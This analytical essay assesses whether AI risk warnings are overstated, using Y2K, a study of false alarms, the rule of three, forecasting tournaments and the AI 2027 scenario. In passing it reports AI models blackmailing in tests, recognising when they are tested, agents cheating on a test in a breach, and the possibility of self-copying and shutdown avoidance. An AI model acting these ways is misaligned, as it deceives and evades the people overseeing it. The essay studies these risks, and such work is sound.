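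The milder version of the Y2K warning was partly right. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public noticed almost none of them. Companies could usually fix the faults quickly. This supports Quiggin's view that organizations should have thoroughly repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the rest when they failed.

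Quiggin also explained why so few people argued for this cheaper approach at the time. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure and gain little if all went well, while one who spent too much could always say that the spending had worked. Officials who decide on AI safeguards may face the same incentives when a danger is well known. Quiggin proposed giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus. He also proposed evaluating costly precautions afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, but its 17-page review contained no analysis of costs and benefits.

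### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

A single case cannot show how often alarms prove false. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and agreed with that description in only four. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers.

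They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
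| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics overlooked another risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution that could create a different risk | 6 | Limits on nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu programme |

The swine flu programme shows that acting on a false alarm can cause harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, so the government suspended the programme.

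Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that had not vaccinated people, so it is easy to rule out vaccination as the reason. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have been a kind of trigger for vaccinating people. Other officials reasonably feared that they could not then distribute it in time, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

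#### Selection of the cases

Four out of 88 is about 5%. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, so this figure measures how often those critics' accusations met the study's definition, not how often alarms prove false. To find out how often governments act against harmless things, researchers would need a random sample of all precautionary rules.

The comparison with missed dangers has the same weakness. An earlier volume from the European Environment Agency, which also published Hansen and Tickner's chapter, consisted of case studies of missed dangers. Its editors had asked industry for examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. Two collections assembled differently cannot show which kind of error is more common.

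#### Criteria for a false alarm

The definition makes false alarms hard to find. Parents' fear of the MMR vaccine lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 would not count either, because a company made it. The definition is reasonable for a study of excessive regulation but less suitable for judging warnings about AI, many of which have not led to any rule.

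The share of alarms that proved false depends heavily on which cases are counted. If only the cases that the study classed as real risks or false alarms count, 4 out of 32 were false, or 12.5%. If the 11 alarms that led to no regulation also count as false, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or 35%. If all the uncertain cases proved false as well, the share would be 47 out of 75, or 63%. Some of the uncertain cases may well prove to be real risks, so 63% is an upper limit, not an estimate.

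The study may also have been too quick to call risks real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, complained that it counted as real some highly uncertain risks where nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. An article from Cambridge Network added that "high confidence" was the researchers' subjective judgement. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might classify some cases differently, and published the list so that people could check.

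Many of the famous supposed false alarms, such as acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, concerned real dangers. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that all or nearly all of these alarms were false, but it does not show that false alarms are rare.

### The rule of three

People often treat a quiet record as proof of safety. A rule from statistics gives the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with such a record. Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper bound, set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

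1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. If nothing has happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability is about 3/n.

The four years without a catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 are weak evidence that AI is safe, because they rule out only a yearly risk above about one in two. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4, or 75% a year, but it is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. If the true risk were 5% a year, four years would still pass without a catastrophe 81% of the time. The 53% figure is not a reason for alarm either, because we would expect the same record if the risk were zero.

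A large audit is much more informative. If auditors check 10,000 randomly chosen tasks by an AI agent and find no serious misbehaviour, the upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Customers who gave the agent 100 million tasks a year could still see up to 30,000 cases. If the auditors would notice only half of the misbehaviour, the audit is equivalent to a perfect check of 5,000 tasks, and the upper bound doubles to 0.06%.

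Both calculations assume that the trials resemble the future, which is doubtful when models change so quickly.

The rule also improves one of Quiggin's arguments about Y2K. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, leaving 65% for 2000. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. But by the rule, the expected number for 1999 could still have been as high as three. Multiplying by 65/35 gives an upper bound of about six critical failures in 2000. Zero was too precise, but six failures would still have been far from the collapse that some people predicted. The calculation would not hold if a single date could set off many failures at once, as the pessimists feared.

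### AI dangers that people underrated

A list of past warnings leaves out any danger that nobody warned about. Several AI dangers turned out worse than most people expected.

- Old software flaws. Researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because attackers seemed unable to use them. As Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, described, a security team then used AI to develop working attacks. The October alarm about mass attacks thus followed two years in which people had taken the same software's flaws too lightly.
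- Accidents during testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted after the Hugging Face breach that they had paid these too little attention.
- Chatbot companions. Most observers failed to foresee some of their harmful effects.
- False claims of fakery. People caught on a genuine recording can say that AI made it, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Masnick considers this a bigger problem than deepfakes that fool people, though he says that the excuse usually fails.

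Neither these examples nor the critics' lists of false alarms are random samples. To judge how useful warnings are, someone would have to start with a list of possible harms, record which ones people warned about, and then see which occurred. Forecasts with dates and probabilities would make this much easier.

Suppose such a list contained 100 possible harms, and people had warned about 30 of them. Six of those 30 happened, and so did 4 of the other 70.

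| | Harm happened | Harm did not happen | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People warned about it | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| Nobody warned about it | 4 | 66 | 6% |

Eighty percent of the warnings were false, but they were still useful because a harm was about three and a half times as likely to happen if people had warned about it. Whether to act on a warning would depend on the cost of the measure. With a 20% chance of a $2 trillion loss, the hypothetical reporting duty would save many times its cost, and the one-year pause would just break even.

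## What would show that a threat is overstated

People can score a warning fairly only if some result would have counted against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the best-known prediction of human extinction from AI fails this requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made that prediction in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the matter, but anyone can check their reasoning.

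### Whether anyone could refute a prediction of doom

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems motives that nobody can predict and that are very unlikely to match human ones. They expect that once such systems became more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own aims. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence first, so they ask what the theory predicts about the systems that exist now. They find no prediction that events could contradict.

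Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's good behaviour reveals little about its motives because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison one another, but they have no such experience with systems more capable than themselves.

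The book's online appendix also cites misbehaviour as support for the theory, including the blackmail tests and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is human rather than alien. Whichever description is better, anyone who counts a bad test result as evidence for the theory must count a good result in the same test as evidence against it, though perhaps weaker evidence.

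Optimists should also count evidence against their view. Barnett and colleagues treat millions of harmless chatbot conversations as evidence of safety, so they should treat the Hugging Face breach as some evidence against it. The breach may be weak evidence, because the agents were cheating on a test, and this kind of cheating was one of the few future risks that Barnett and colleagues had called plausible.

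A theory that makes few early predictions can still be true. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Barnett and colleagues, accepts that arguments for extinction risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but denies that this makes them wrong. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, and nothing heavier than 10 tonnes has ever crossed it. Years of safe crossings are not evidence against her claim, because everyone expected them. But she could measure how far the bridge bends under 10 tonnes and then 20, or test a sample of the steel. If she said that no such measurement could test her claim, others would have little reason to believe it.

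An engineer who says a bridge is safe at 40 tonnes has to meet the same demand for evidence as one who says it will collapse. If two theories predict the same observations until the dangerous moment, nothing observed before then can show which is right. Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two expected powerful AI when most people did not. That correct prediction counts against people who thought powerful AI was impossible, but not against Barnett and colleagues, who also expect it.

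The two sides disagree on one point that researchers can study now. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period when AI can resist control only in some circumstances and developers find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a fix developed on weak systems must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. It would favour Barnett and colleagues if fixes made for one generation of models kept working in the next, more capable one, while it would favour Yudkowsky and Soares if the fixes kept failing, or only appeared to work because models recognized the tests. The evidence so far is mixed, since models blackmail less often in tests but have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested.

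A deadline does little to test a low-probability prediction, because survival is likely whether the estimate is right or too high. People who hold an estimate like Hubinger's 10% therefore need to say what earlier signs they expect.

### What forecasting studies have found

The largest attempt to collect such expectations was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it had 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or another relevant field, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

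The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor report these figures in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

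By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
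| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so the real advantage is much smaller.

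Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts did worse. Devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. One explanation is that experts expect more change in their own fields, which proved right for AI and wrong for carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

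The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to distrust their forecasts of the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to reject their low estimate of extinction risk, as a second study helps to explain.

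#### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. It published the outcome in 2024, and its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes that outcome. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff of the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group, so the 22 people do not represent experts or forecasters in general.

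A group of sceptics and a group worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. If a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% became certain that this would happen, their estimate would rise only to about 0.13%, unless the earlier arrival of such AI also made it more dangerous. The institute found that learning whether AI had progressed in many abilities would not change people's estimates much. AI's rapid progress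 since 2023 therefore does less to settle this dispute than people on either side often assume.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. The worried group would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such finding. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points).

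The small effect is partly to be expected. If one question could settle most of a disagreement, and people already had a good idea of the answer, they would disagree less to begin with. The two groups were also interested in different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes mostly concerned research on making AI behave as intended, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Research that resolves one group's doubts may therefore not affect the other's.

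Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Someone who expects to have four more centuries to prepare can accept most of the argument that AI is dangerous and still oppose urgent restrictions.

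The Hugging Face breach was a real incident of roughly the kind that sceptics said would shift their views, although the agents were not trying to avoid shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they update their views as they said they would. Researchers should ask them privately, because both groups also said they would be strongly influenced by whether their peers changed their minds.

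### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can predict car accidents from past ones, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts. People who forecast extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a tested theory, so their numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a probability alone doesn't provide any.

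Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates of small risks are accurate, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the forecasters apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

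The conclusion that nobody could in practice detect a forecaster exaggerating one-in-a-million risks to 1% is too strong. Detection takes so many forecasts because the scores average over all of them, but someone could instead look only at the events the forecaster gave a 1% chance. If 300 independent events of this kind each had a true probability of one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If the 1% estimates were accurate, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. The harder problem is that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to predicting human extinction from AI, and nobody can test whether it does.

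*A case for nuanced risk assessment* replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can track who has predicted AI progress well. Its author disclosed working for the forecasting site Metaculus. The reply is persuasive for near-term milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting. The tournament supports their doubts about forecasting extinction, since good short-term forecasters disagreed about that risk.

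A government that doesn't state a probability still has to judge how likely the danger is. If it rejects a pause with a break-even probability of 20%, it is acting as if the danger were less likely than that, or as if the pause would not work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event and needs the same support as the forecasts they reject. Their safest recommendation is to prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates.

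Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking for more than one number for a risk. He imagines a six-sided die on which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. From the visible sides alone, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance about the hidden sides, which readers can't see if they are given only the 1/3.

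Two experts who both say there is a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe could mean very different things. One might have strong evidence for safety, putting 25% of the weight on catastrophe, 75% against it and none on not knowing. The other might put 0.1% on catastrophe, 0.3% against it and 99.6% on not knowing, which gives the same ratio of one to three. Lohn recommends asking every expert how strong the evidence is for the harm and, separately, how strong it is against. The first expert's answer would support a decision now, while the second's would mainly support paying for research. His method doesn't settle how cautious a government should be when most of the weight is on not knowing.

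### Seven questions to ask about a risk narrative

Questions about evidence are easier to answer than questions about the probability of doom. The table lists seven questions about evidence and, for each, one result that would count against a threat and one that would count for it.

| Question | Counts against the threat | Counts for the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Did a dated prediction come true? | The date passed without the harm or the early signs that supporters expected. | The signs appeared on time, and critics had not expected them. |
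| What happened in a comparison group? | The harm is just as common where people do not use AI. | It is more common with AI, in otherwise similar groups. |
| Can outsiders repeat the finding? | Independent teams with good access cannot. | They get the same result. |
| Does it happen under ordinary conditions? | A large, well-monitored sample of real use shows almost none. | It occurs in real use without special prompting. |
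| What is the trend across model generations? | More capable models do it less, even in tests they do not recognize. | It increases as models improve. |
| Do the defences work? | They stop realistic attempts, including new ones. | Attempts get through, and recovery is slow. |
| Do supporters revise after a miss? | They move the date and stay just as confident. | They explain the miss, change their estimate and make a new prediction. |

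The last question is about the witnesses, not the danger itself.

Some questions about a threat will have no answer yet, and what that implies depends on how confident the claim was. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves no room for doubt, so unanswered questions are enough to show that it is overstated. Showing that extinction is too unlikely to worry about would take separate evidence.

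The same questions apply to a claim of safety, with the last two columns of the table swapped. For example, someone who says existing law can deal with AI fraud should predict how much fraud there will be in two years and become less confident if there is far more than they predicted.

The comparison group often matters most, as with the fear that AI will wipe out entry-level jobs. Suppose hiring of new graduates falls by 20% in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer support, and by 15% in nursing and construction, where AI can do much less. If hiring in the two groups had previously risen and fallen together, AI would probably account for about 5 of the 20 points, and a weak economy for the rest.

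Even the 5-point gap between the two groups could have another cause, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people. If those companies kept hiring experienced programmers but stopped hiring new ones, AI would become a more likely explanation. The claim would also need a date and a size, because a 5% fall in hiring is not a mass loss of jobs. The fear of mass job loss would look overstated if the gap stayed at 5 points while AI became much more capable, and better founded if the gap widened with each generation of models.

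### Applying the questions to "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes more checkable predictions than almost all other risk narratives. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

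#### The dated predictions

The AI Futures Project scored its scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). On quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

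People who grade their own work have many chances to be generous. The group chose the less flattering of two averages, since the median of its individual predictions would have given 84%. But one result depended heavily on the choice of target. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as the group's model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as in its originally published graph, which contained an error.

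AI Futures Project's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to roughly 70–90%. AI may have caught up somewhat, but the group had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including its badly wrong predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores. It acknowledged other misses, such as a prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster found by early March that one of their January predictions, about the length of software tasks AI could do, was already clearly too low. The misses in *AI 2027* therefore do not show that forecasters in general exaggerate AI progress.

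#### Comparison groups and real work

The scenario depends on AI making AI researchers much faster, so the best evidence would come from comparing similar researchers with and without it. METR ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers using early-2025 tools and found that they worked more slowly with AI. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

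In surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding, and their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The surveys are more relevant than a benchmark because they concern real work at a leading company, but they had no comparison group, and outsiders cannot repeat them. Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

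Outside graders have been more cautious. *Situational awareness* (2026), a scorecard for another forecast made in 2024, left open the prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, because nobody had demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish. Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. That is closer to autonomous research, but people were still supervising the work.

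#### The trend and how much depends on it

The AI Futures Project now extrapolates from the speed-up in coding. It assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. The time until AI can replace a company's programmers is then

doubling time × log₂((target speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the present speed-up at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months. The table changes only the present speed-up.

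| Present speed-up | Source | Time until AI replaces programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | The top of METR's range | 33 months |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 months |

All three dates are within three years, so the doubling time matters more than the choice between them. If the doubling time were 15 months, Kokotajlo's figure would rise to more than five years. His estimate relies heavily on the staff surveys, which would exaggerate the trend if employees had become steadily more enthusiastic about AI for other reasons.

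#### Defences and revisions

The main defence against a disaster of this kind is people's ability to check research done by AI. The UK AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which is a bad sign. A more direct test would be to plant faults in AI-written research and count how many the reviewers catch.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. During 2025 it moved its dates later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI replacing programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland wrote that when *AI 2027* came out, his median for a similar milestone was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. People who read the scenario as the group's best guess would therefore have thought the danger nearer than Lifland did.

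One revision limits the forecasts to the case where AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to refute. If companies slow down, as several of their leaders proposed in September 2026, predicted developments that arrive late will not count as misses. This condition is reasonable for a forecast meant to inform policy, but it creates a version of the prevention problem.

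The evidence suggests that *AI 2027* overstated how close AI research was to being automated, though by a couple of years at most if the present trend continues. It does not suggest that automation is unlikely. The predicted leap from automated coding to superintelligence within a year is untested because it could not have begun yet, and none of these measurements shows whether it would end in disaster.

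A repeat of METR's study could test the trend fairly soon. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, the speed-up should rise from 2 to about 6 within a year. A well-run trial that found it still near 1.2 would be strong evidence against the forecast, and a result near 6 would be hard for sceptics to dismiss.
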